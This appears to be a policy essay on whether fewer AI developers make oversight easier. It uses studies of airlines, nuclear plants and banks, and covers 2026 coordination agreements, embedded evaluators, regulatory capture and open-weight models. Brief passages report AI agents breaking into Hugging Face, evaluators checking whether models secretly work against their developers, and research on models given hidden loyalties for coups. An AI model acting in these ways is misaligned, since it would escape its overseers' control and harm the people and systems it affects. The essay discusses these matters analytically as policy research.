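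The MAX is famous because it crashed, while planes that fly for thirty years without trouble get little attention. Any argument from past disasters therefore relies on a biased sample. Suppose one large supplier has a failure that harms 1,000 people, while a hundred small suppliers each have a failure that harms 10. The total harm is the same, but only the large supplier's failure gets a congressional investigation. The AT&T, CrowdStrike and cloud failures also drew attention because each affected many people at once. Such cases are good evidence of how concentrated industries fail but very poor evidence of how often they fail, which we can estimate only from studies that also count the years without failures.

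### Do profitable airlines crash less?

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. Accidents are rare, so the study treated the number that airline $i$ had in year $t$ as a random count with an average of

$$D_{it}\,e^{X_{it}\beta},$$

where $D$ is its number of flights in thousands and $X$ contains things that might affect risk, such as flight length, experience and operating in Alaska. $X$ also includes the airline's operating margin in the previous year, meaning profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue. Using the previous year's profit helps with an obvious difficulty, which is that a crash costs money and could therefore cause a loss rather than result from one.

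An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher had about 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 per million flights. This estimate is only 1.8 times its standard error, so it could fairly easily be due to chance. But the effect was larger and more certain when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. That comparison also makes it less likely that good management explains both the profits and the safety.

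Small airlines seem to account for most of the effect. In the comparison of each airline with itself over time, the same rise in margin went with about a fifth fewer accidents for small airlines, but had no clear effect for large ones. Data on less serious incidents in the 1980s showed the same difference, with small and mid-sized airlines on one side and large airlines on the other, though some airlines may report incidents less honestly than others. The difference may arise because the FAA watches the biggest airlines more closely, which leaves them less freedom to cut back on safety in a bad year.

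Rose's data also cover the deregulation of 1978, when the United States let airlines set their own fares and new competitors enter. Accident risk showed no sign of rising afterwards. In one version of the model, risk fell by about 7% a year over the three decades, or nearly 90% in total. Competition grew, but the FAA kept enforcing the safety rules.

Peter Madsen of BYU later found a more complicated link between profit and safety. He analysed 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 and found that they were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which an airline missed or beat its profit target, its chance of an accident was 7% lower. The danger may be greatest when a company is close to its target, because a small cut in spending might be enough to reach it. An airline far below its target can't reach it by postponing some maintenance.

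Rose measured how profitable an airline was, while Madsen measured how far it was from its own goal. Both studies fit the idea that managers economise on safety when the money matters most to them, but their results differ on whether that happens in the worst years. Neither study tested whether the number of competitors an airline had affected its safety.

### Nuclear plants under new owners

For most of their history, American nuclear power plants belonged to local monopolies that could usually pass their costs on to customers. Around 2000, about half of the country's reactors passed to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would put profit before safety.

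In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared reactors that were sold with reactors that were not, before and after the sales. This method, difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected all reactors at once, such as a new federal rule. The safety measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires, workers' radiation exposure and serious rule violations. Hausman found little evidence that safety worsened at the reactors that were sold, and on some measures it improved.

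The explanation is probably that at a nuclear plant, many of the faults that threaten safety also stop production. If electricity sells for $50 a megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor that is out of action loses

$$1{,}000 \times 24 \times 50 = \$1.2 \text{ million}$$

a day. Under the old arrangement, customers might have covered much of that, whereas the new owners lost it themselves. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, Davis and Wolfram (2012) found that the reactors in deregulated markets produced about 10% more power, mostly because they had fewer and shorter outages.

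The same $1.2 million can also tempt an owner to put off a necessary shutdown. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The owner had resisted an earlier shutdown for inspection, and the federal regulator had agreed to a delay. Meltdowns are too rare for Hausman's data to rule out a slightly higher risk of one under profit-seeking owners.

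The sales also concentrated the industry, since a few companies bought reactors from many small owners. This makes it hard to tell whether the profit motive or the buyers' greater experience explains the results. Federal inspectors stayed at every plant throughout, so the study provides little evidence of how the profit motive affects safety without inspection.

### Hostages of each other

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation but frightened the public about every nuclear plant in the country. Within the year, the companies that ran those plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another.

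INPO sends teams, which include engineers from other companies, to each plant about every two years. They spend weeks watching people work and then grade the plant. The public doesn't see the grades, but the chief executives see one another's at a meeting. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premiums.

The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the system *Hostages of Each Other*. Another accident anywhere could have led the government to close every plant, so the best operators had a strong reason to worry about the worst ones. They also had a financial reason, because under American law the owners of all the other reactors have to help pay if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. The maximum is more than $150 million for each reactor.

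INPO's peer pressure had some force, but at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania it was not enough until the government acted. INPO criticised the plant for years with little result. In 1987, the federal regulator shut the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO knew which managers were responsible, and it then sent the company's directors a damning assessment of its management. The company's top two executives soon left. INPO's inspectors also failed to prevent the damage at Davis-Besse.

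Chemical companies tried something similar after a gas leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Their programme, Responsible Care, originally had no outside inspectors and no real penalties. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. A shared reputation gives each company a reason to want the others to behave well, but it also lets a careless company benefit from the group's good name.

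In 1979, most nuclear operators were local monopolies that never competed for the same customers, so an engineer from one company could show another how to fix a valve without losing business. INPO survived when many plants later began to compete in the electricity market, but starting it under those conditions would have been much harder.

### Does competition make banks reckless?

Economists have argued about this for decades. One side thinks that a bank with little competition is careful because it has valuable future profits to protect. Suppose a bank can make a safe loan that earns 5, or a risky one that earns 12 half the time and bankrupts the bank otherwise. If the bank fails, its depositors or their insurer bear the loss, so the risky loan is worth $0.5 \times 12 = 6$ to the owners. Let $V$ be the value of staying in business. The owners prefer the safe loan if

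$$5 + V > 6 + \tfrac{1}{2}V, \quad \text{so} \quad V > 2.$$

If competition pushes the value of future profits below 2, the same owners will gamble.

Boyd and De Nicoló (2005) made the main counterargument in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*. Banks with little competition charge higher interest, and borrowers take bigger risks to afford it. Competition lowers interest rates, so more loans are repaid.

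These theories are hard to test by comparing places with many banks and places with few, because new banks tend to open where business is already good. The better studies look for a change in competition unrelated to local conditions.

| Study | What changed competition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022), *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* | A nineteenth-century rule that made it more expensive to start a bank in a town above a certain size | Where entry was easier, banks lent more, took more risk and were more likely to fail |
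| Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017), *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* | American states letting in banks from other states at different times | More competition lowered banks' profits and raised their risk |
| Goetz (2018), *Competition and Bank Stability* | States gradually removing barriers to entering urban markets | More competition made banks less likely to fail and reduced their bad loans |

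The first study has an unusually clean design. A national bank needed at least $50,000 of capital to open in a town of up to 6,000 people, and $100,000 in a larger one. When a census showed that a town had passed 6,000, the higher requirement applied only to new banks. The study could therefore compare similar existing banks in similar towns, some better protected from new rivals than others. Federal deposit insurance didn't exist yet, so competition can apparently encourage risk even without that source of moral hazard.

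The other two studies examined the same wave of deregulation and reached opposite conclusions. They measured competition and risk differently, and may have captured different effects on different banks. Banking therefore gives no general answer. But the argument that competition makes banks safer depends on interest rates and borrowers, which have no obvious equivalent in AI. The argument about future profits applies to AI much more easily, because the same survival motive can make an AI developer careful.

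### When the customer wants a lenient inspector

New York requires drivers to have their cars' emissions tested, and private garages do the testing. A driver whose car fails must pay for repairs, while the pollution from a car that wrongly passes mostly harms other people. The state capped the test fee, so garages couldn't compete much on price.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. They were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed, which suggests that those customers could easily find another garage. Competitors were not assigned at random, so differences between neighbourhoods might explain some of the pattern, but its direction is what one would expect. In this market, competition gave drivers the leniency they wanted.

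Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this without reducing the number of inspectors. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution.

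### Which of these conditions does AI have?

In these industries, profit and safety went together fairly well when a company could afford to be careful, paid for its own failures, and had outside inspectors who noticed when something went wrong. These conditions mattered more than the number of competitors. Frontier AI companies only partly meet them.

| Condition | Evidence from other industries | Frontier AI |
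|---|---|---|
| No financial distress | Small airlines had more accidents after poor years | Partly. The leading developers have plenty of cash, but also enormous spending commitments |
| The company pays for the harm | Nuclear operators help pay for each other's accidents | Only up to what the company is worth |
| Inspectors whom the company does not choose | Lenient garages in New York; honest auditors in Gujarat | Mostly missing. Developers largely decide who tests their models and what the testers can see |
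| Failures that people notice | A crash or a reactor shutdown is obvious | True of outages and break-ins, but not of a model that gives slightly worse medical advice |
| Shared reports of near misses | Pilots' reports to NASA | Patchy. Developers publish some incidents, often weeks later and in their own words |

The lack of inspection is probably the most important gap, because inspection can partly make up for the others. Regulators had inspected large airlines and nuclear plants closely for decades before the changes that Rose and Hausman studied, so those studies don't show that profit-seeking AI developers will be equally safe without such inspectors.

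AI also lacks a stable product to inspect. An aircraft type may keep the same basic design for thirty years, which gives investigators time to learn from each accident and fix the rest of the fleet. A frontier model may be out of date within months, and most of its users may have moved to the next one before anyone has counted enough failures to judge it.

The AI industry has some of the conditions that made INPO possible. Among the industry's collective-action problems, Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists the damage that an "AI Three Mile Island" would do to every developer's reputation. Unlike the nuclear operators of 1979, though, AI developers compete for the same customers. A developer that helps a rival fix a dangerous flaw may help it win the next contract, and one that keeps quiet may gain customers when the rival's model fails, provided the public doesn't blame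 the whole industry.

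## Are a few developers easier to oversee?

The shortage of outside AI inspectors is an argument for concentration, because a few inspectors can keep up with a few developers. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models. This let one small organisation examine most of the leading developers in a single exercise. With forty developers, METR would have had to choose a few, without knowing whether the rest were similar.

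Agreements are also easier with fewer parties. An agreement among three companies requires trust between three pairs of them, while one among ten requires it between 45. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word, there is an 81% chance that two rivals both will, but only a 39% chance that all nine will in a group of ten. Every extra developer also has another set of model weights that somebody could steal.

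### One mistaken judgement is enough

Having fewer developers can help even when all of them mean well. If several people can each take a step that affects everyone, whoever is most optimistic about it decides for all of them. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose a new model is too dangerous to release, and $n$ developers can each build it. They study the danger separately, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the model is safe. The chance that at least one releases it is

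$$1 - 0.9^n,$$

which is 10% with one developer, 27% with three and 65% with ten. Nobody in this example is reckless, since each developer judges correctly nine times out of ten.

Now suppose three developers vote, and none releases the model unless a majority thinks it is safe. The chance of release falls to

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%.$$

If three developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, and any of them can release it alone, the chance of a mistaken release is 27%, compared with 10% for a single developer. If the three decide by majority vote, the chance falls to 2.8%, because two of them can overrule the third's mistake. The unilateralist's curse is therefore an argument for fewer developers mainly when they can't commit to a joint decision. If all three relied on the same faulty test, both the 27% and the 2.8% would move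 back towards 10%.

### What the developers agreed to in 2026

The first big attempt at coordination came two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that they wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Endorsing it required little of them, because it didn't call for a pause.

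Amodei went further on 12 September, in an essay that called for a slower pace, independent evaluators working within each company, and cooperation between governments. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk voiced support. But Anthropic promised only to bring in evaluators on its own, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

On 29 September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each agreed to have internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord is not a law and does not establish a common auditor or testing method.

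| Step | What it commits anyone to do | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing | Two developers have endorsed it |
| Anthropic's promise, September | Give outside evaluators the access an employee has | Six METR researchers have this access |
| OpenAI's promise, September | The same | Agreements with four evaluators, on narrower terms |
| White House accord, September | Voluntary controls and audits, with no limit on speed | The companies have agreed dates for the main steps |

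Anthropic's arrangement is the most substantial. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic can't block their reports. It can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of its models' architecture, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks each removal was justified.

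Six evaluators may still be too few. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. If he's right, that strengthens the case for having few developers, because evaluators could not cover twenty companies if they can barely cover one.

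OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months to look for signs that its models secretly work against their developers. METR will study one large training run, although it had proposed a much broader survey. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests and can't publish results about models the company uses only internally. The fourth evaluator, Goodfire, will study what happens inside the models.

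thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that this falls well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read staff messages on Slack, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That criticism seems fair, although OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase.

OpenAI had also fired three employees in October. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them said they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, while OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who fear losing their jobs will probably tell evaluators less.

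The accord is at an earlier stage. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They only "aim" to have their board committees meet by that date. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* adds that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that most of them belong to.

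So a few developers found it fairly easy to agree on inspection, but none of these steps limits how fast anyone can develop AI. In Gan's model, a shared speed limit did far more than one company's restraint.

### When can rivals hold each other back?

In January 2026, Hassabis said he would probably support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was "very hard". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why such an agreement is so hard. Their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, works out when two rivals will hold back without a government forcing them to.

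In the later model, each company chooses how fast to improve its AI. Safety research advances at a fixed speed $g$, a fraction of the companies' top speed. Whenever the leading AI is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. A company's profits grow with its own capability at rate $\alpha$ and shrink with its rival's at rate $\beta$. If the risk is constant, two levels of risk matter:

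$$(1-g)(\alpha-\beta) \quad \text{and} \quad (1-g)\alpha.$$

In an invented example, racing ahead of safety research adds 20 percentage points a year to a company's profit growth, and a rival's racing subtracts 15. The two levels are then 5% and 20% a year.

- If the risk of disaster is below 5% a year, the companies can't sustain restraint. When both race, their profits grow 5 points faster, which is worth the risk to them.
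- Between 5% and 20%, both would be better off holding back, and they can do so if each expects the other to. But a company that expects its rival to race will race too, because slowing down alone would cost it 20 points.
- Above 20%, slowing down can pay even if the rival keeps racing, so a permanent race is no longer stable.

In the middle range, restraint lasts only if each company can see what its rival is doing. Otherwise, the rival can secretly race with models it hasn't released and build up a lasting lead before anyone responds. Restraint breaks down if this racing can stay hidden long enough to be profitable, and how long that takes depends on the risk. In the example, if safety research moves at half the top speed and companies discount future profits by 15% a year, the model's formulas give a limit of about eight months when the risk is 6% a year, and about 40 months when it is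 10%.

Embedded evaluators could therefore help companies slow down as well as check that they are careful. But to help them slow down, evaluators must be able to tell rivals how capable the hidden models are. Transluce, for example, can't publish what it finds about OpenAI's internal models.

Faster detection can also backfire. In *Racing to Ruin*, a company that stops can't restart, and each company would like the other to stop first. If the companies only partly trust each other, better monitoring can encourage each to wait for proof that its rival has stopped. Similarly, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) finds in its model of the "suicide region" that verification slows the race during development but makes the final stage less stable.

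These models offer only limited support for keeping the number of developers small. Fudenberg and Koh show that their main result holds for any number of companies if everyone can instantly see who has stopped. Having fewer companies helps mostly because real companies are hard to monitor and trust.

Like Gan's model, these count only the companies' own losses. In the example, two companies that cooperate perfectly would still race at a risk of 4% a year. Cooperation can also come too late to stop the race if AI is already so far ahead of safety research that waiting for the research to catch up would take too long.

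### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

American competition law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to produce less is a classic example. If three developers agreed to delay their next models, that could look much like an agreement to produce less.

Developers who agree to limit competition for safety reasons may still violate antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that competitors can't defend such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

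*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can stop developers from working together. Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on this in 2024. Instead, the two federal competition agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors that December.

The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing accident reports or testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, doesn't directly reduce what either company sells, but a joint pause does. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous abilities would stop some of its work and notify the others, who would stop related work until they had suitable safeguards. Each company can lawfully decide to pause on its own, and Congress could require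 all of them to pause, but the legality of a private agreement to pause is less clear. Felstead proposes laws or official guidance that would protect genuine safety cooperation.

The law has good reason to be suspicious, because during a pause the leading developers could stop paying for ever larger training runs and keep selling their existing models without worrying that a better one would appear in seven weeks. Critics of the pacing proposals have warned that government intervention might mainly protect incumbents. An honest pause and a cartel could look much the same at first, so it matters who decides when the pause ends. If an outside body decides, using published criteria, the companies have less chance to prolong the pause for profit.

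### How a few companies can escape oversight

When there are few companies to inspect, each one also has more power over its inspectors. This can lead to what economists call regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Suppose a safety rule would cost the industry $300 million a year and be worth $3 a year to each of 300 million people. The rule is worth three times what it costs, but hardly anyone will campaign for $3. Three companies that would each lose $100 million will hire lobbyists to fight the rule, while thirty companies that would each lose $10 million have less reason to, and each would prefer to let the others pay for the lobbying.

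However, rival developers sometimes lobby against each other, and a single developer would have no rival to oppose it. Greg Brockman of OpenAI helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that began in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger rules.

Evaluators are in a weak position for a similar reason. If there are only three frontier developers, an evaluator that offends one may lose access to a third of the companies it could assess. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for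 the work and that the two companies already had a joint business group. Other evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before hiring it as an evaluator.

The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests a remedy in which a central fund pays the evaluators and someone other than the developers assigns them. The fund would be easy to set up with only a few rich companies to charge, but those companies could also lobby against it.

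Capture makes inspection weaker. A company can also become so important that the government can't afford to let it fail, which may lead to moral hazard:

1. Hospitals, banks and government agencies come to depend on one developer.
2. The developer borrows heavily to build data centres. If it went bankrupt, its customers could lose a service they can't quickly replace.
3. Investors therefore expect the government to rescue it.
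4. Lenders who expect a rescue worry less about losing their money, so they charge less interest and ask fewer questions.
5. The developer takes bigger risks, because its owners keep the gains while taxpayers may bear part of the losses.
6. If the risks pay off, the company grows, and a rescue becomes even more likely the next time.

For example, a developer might consider an investment with a 70% chance of gaining $30 billion and a 30% chance of losing $100 billion. On average it loses

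$$0.3 \times 100 - 0.7 \times 30 = \$9 \text{ billion},$$

so a developer and lenders that expected to bear the whole loss would refuse. If they expect taxpayers to cover half of it, the investment gains them $6 billion on average. An expected rescue of anything over 30% of the loss is enough to make it attractive.

The International AI Safety Report of 2025 called the evidence for this kind of moral hazard mixed. A rescue doesn't always reward the owners. When the US government rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, it took nearly 80% of the company, so existing shareholders lost most of their ownership, although the creditors did well. A government could also keep a failed developer's models running under a new owner without saving the company.

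The number of developers affects whether a government can credibly refuse to bail one out. In November 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout on the grounds that America had at least five major frontier developers and others would take the place of any that failed. Such a refusal would be much harder to believe if there were only one developer.

### Should there be only one project?

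Some people want to concentrate the most advanced AI development in a single project. In 2023, the investor Ian Hogarth suggested moving the most dangerous research to a secure "island" under government control. The same year, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project, but its aim was to win the AI race.

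The safety case is strongest for a single international project. If it had no rivals, it would have no reason to hurry, and governments could concentrate their best guards and inspectors in one place. A national project would still have rivals abroad. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that an American Manhattan Project for AI would alarm China and could provoke sabotage. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought concluded that merging Western developers would probably do more harm than good. They were unsure whether it would improve security, since a single project is easier to guard but attracts more determined spies.

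Their biggest concern was concentration of power. A company with no rivals could raise prices, slant its models' answers or deny its critics access. The worst case is a coup. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. Advanced AI could replace them and obey a few leaders. Those leaders could also give models secret loyalties before other people depended on those models. A government that ran the only project would already control the army and the police.

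Rivals provide some protection against this. They can test each other's models for hidden loyalties, hire people who resign in protest and sell to customers who want to leave. In May 2025, someone at xAI changed the instructions for its chatbot Grok, which then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Users noticed almost immediately, and other chatbots were not doing it. A subtler change would be harder to detect, especially without another developer's model for comparison.

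Several governments could run a project together and require every member's consent before using a new model. That would make the model harder for one government to misuse, but it would reverse the unilateralist's curse by letting any one member block a safe model. If ten members each had an independent 10% chance of mistakenly rejecting a safe model, at least one would block it 65% of the time. Governments would also have to persuade one another to stop their own companies first. By December 2026, six companies from a single country had agreed to hire auditors but not on a limit on the speed of development.

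## Does open release of model weights reduce these risks?

In an open release, a developer publishes its model's weights, and from then on anyone with enough computing power can run the model. Governments could instead try to make AI safer by gathering the most advanced work into one guarded project, which is nearly the opposite policy.

Releasing model weights openly protects users well against outages and withdrawn access. It protects them less against flaws that many products share, and a developer that releases a dangerous model can never recall it.

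### Three kinds of openness

Most AI models that people call "open source" are only open-weight, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The developer publishes the model's parameters but keeps the training data and code private. A fully open-source release includes those too, under a licence that puts few limits on their use. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes its Olmo models this way. A developer can also publish research findings without releasing a model, as Google did in 2017 with the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models.

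| What the developer publishes | What other people can do | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run, study and modify the finished model | A way to check what the model learned from |
| Weights, training data and code | Also look for faults in the data and retrain the model without them | Usually, the money to retrain it |
| Research findings | Use the same methods in their own models | The model itself |

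How much open release helps also depends on the licence. According to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 and OpenAI's gpt-oss all use Apache 2.0, which the owner can't revoke at will. Meta's Llama models use Meta's own licence, which has more conditions. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of downloads from the platform Hugging Face, found that licences allowing any use were losing share to licences with rules about acceptable use. A company that broke those rules could lose the legal right to use a model, even if the model still ran on the company's own computers.

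### Who argues for open release

In spring 2023, LAION, a German non-profit that publishes training data, petitioned for a publicly funded supercomputing centre for open AI research, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. That October, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, organised a joint statement rejecting the idea that only tight proprietary control of AI can protect against large-scale harm. In a July 2024 essay, Mark Zuckerberg argued that releasing model weights openly made business sense for Meta.

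The most prominent recent appeal is Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) credits Microsoft with organising it and counts 235 companies among its signatories. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI signed although they offer mostly closed models. Anthropic did not sign the letter.

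These people make at least five separate claims:

| Claim | Who has made it | Failure it would reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Users can change supplier or run the model themselves | Zuckerberg; Nvidia's letter | Outages |
| No supplier can withdraw the model or change it | Zuckerberg | Withdrawal of access; silent changes |
| Outsiders can find faults | Mozilla's statement; Nvidia's letter | Hidden flaws and sabotage |
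| Defenders get tools as good as the attackers' | Nvidia's letter | Misuse |
| No company controls the technology | Mozilla's statement; Zuckerberg; Nvidia's letter | Bad decisions by a developer's leaders |

Companies on both sides of the open-weights debate have money at stake. Analysts told The Daily Upside that cheap open models help Nvidia by drawing spending away from closed models and towards its chips. They may also leave Nvidia's biggest customers with less money to design their own chips. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed developers stand to gain from tighter scrutiny of open-weight models. David Sacks has warned that such scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture.

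### Outages, withdrawals and silent changes

Forlini (2026) reported that ChatGPT had its second outage in three days in early September 2026, and that Claude and Grok went down too. A hospital that used one of these services and kept another as a backup could have had trouble with both. If it had run an open-weight model on its own computers, it could have kept working.

Not every hospital could run the largest models, though. GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, has 744 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 744 gigabytes, so just loading the model would take ten GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most users of a model that size will rent it from a hosting company. They are still better off than customers of a closed model because several companies can host the same weights and customers can move between them, although those hosts may all rent the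 same data centres.

Smaller models are much easier to run at home, since a model with fewer than 10 billion parameters fits on one good graphics card. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models and found that models of this size accounted for about three-quarters of downloads.

Nobody can switch off a downloaded model the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on government orders. But a government can still forbid people to use one. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese developers accused of stealing American research. A hospital would probably obey a ban on using a model even though its copy still worked.

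A developer can also stop publishing new versions. Meta, long the company most associated with open weights, released its first closed model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Anyone who had built a product on Llama still had the weights, but they would gradually fall behind newer models.

Keeping an old version also has advantages. Anthropic's customers had no say when a routing error made Claude worse in 2025. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, says Anthropic also had a policy that could deliberately and quietly degrade answers for users who seemed to be training competing models. He says Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. A hospital that runs its own copy can test one version thoroughly and then keep it. This may be the main benefit of open weights for a hospital, which is unlikely to notice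 a silent change by itself.

### Finding faults and fixing them

Mozilla's signatories argued that public scrutiny makes technology safer. Outsiders who have the weights can examine a model's internal workings and run tests that a closed developer might not allow. Bengio and colleagues agree that this makes people more likely to find flaws, but they add that it doesn't guarantee they will. The Heartbleed security flaw went unnoticed in public code for two years, and code is far easier to read than a model's weights, which are billions of numbers with no explanation.

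Attackers can study the weights too. They may search an open model for weaknesses that similar closed models share, without triggering the closed developer's monitoring.

Fixing a fault is harder than finding it. A closed developer can correct its model for everyone at once, while an open developer can only publish a corrected version and hope that people adopt it, as the maintainers of Log4j had to. Fixes are harder to adopt for models than for ordinary software because many products use a derivative, a version that somebody has retrained for a particular purpose. The derivative's maker has to retrain the corrected model and test the result.

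Suppose 70% of makers do this within a year. The fix then reaches 70% of the models derived directly from the original, but only $0.7 \times 0.7 = 49\%$ of the models derived from those. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that about 7% of downloads were of models at least two steps removed from the original.

### Most derivatives come from one family

A platform with millions of open models looks varied, but many of them have the same ancestor. Lambert and Brand found that Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 942 million of 2.04 billion tracked downloads by March 2026, or 46%. In February 2026, people built 69% of new derivatives on Qwen and 11% on Llama. If someone picked two new derivatives at random, the chance that both came from Qwen or both from Llama would be

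$$0.69^2 + 0.11^2 \approx 49\%.$$

Downloads are only a rough guide to use. An automated test may download the same small model thousands of times, and a bank may serve millions of customers with a model it downloaded once. Figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, show open-model use split more evenly. In January 2026, DeepSeek had 31% and Xiaomi had 27%. Meta's share had fallen to zero from 37% a year earlier, though the figures cover only the ten most-used open models each month.

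Leadership can therefore change quickly among open models, as it does among closed ones. Concentration also does less harm among open models in one respect, because Alibaba can't take Qwen offline for people who already have it. But a flaw or hidden sabotage in a popular Qwen model could end up in thousands of products with other names, whose users may not know they depend on Alibaba's work. Two open-weight products from different companies may therefore be poor backups for each other, because both could contain the same flaw.

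### One place to get them

Hugging Face is the main place where people share open models. Nvidia, which agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for $12.93 billion, says more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use it. The deal had not closed by early December, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the target.

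If Hugging Face went down, models already downloaded would still work, but software that fetches a model each time it starts might fail. Tampering would be worse, because an attacker who replaced a popular file could reach everyone who downloaded it afterwards. The July 2026 breach by OpenAI's agents showed that intruders can get into Hugging Face's systems. There is some protection against both problems. Developers can publish a digital fingerprint of each file elsewhere, so that users can detect an altered copy, and other sites, such as ModelScope, also distribute models.

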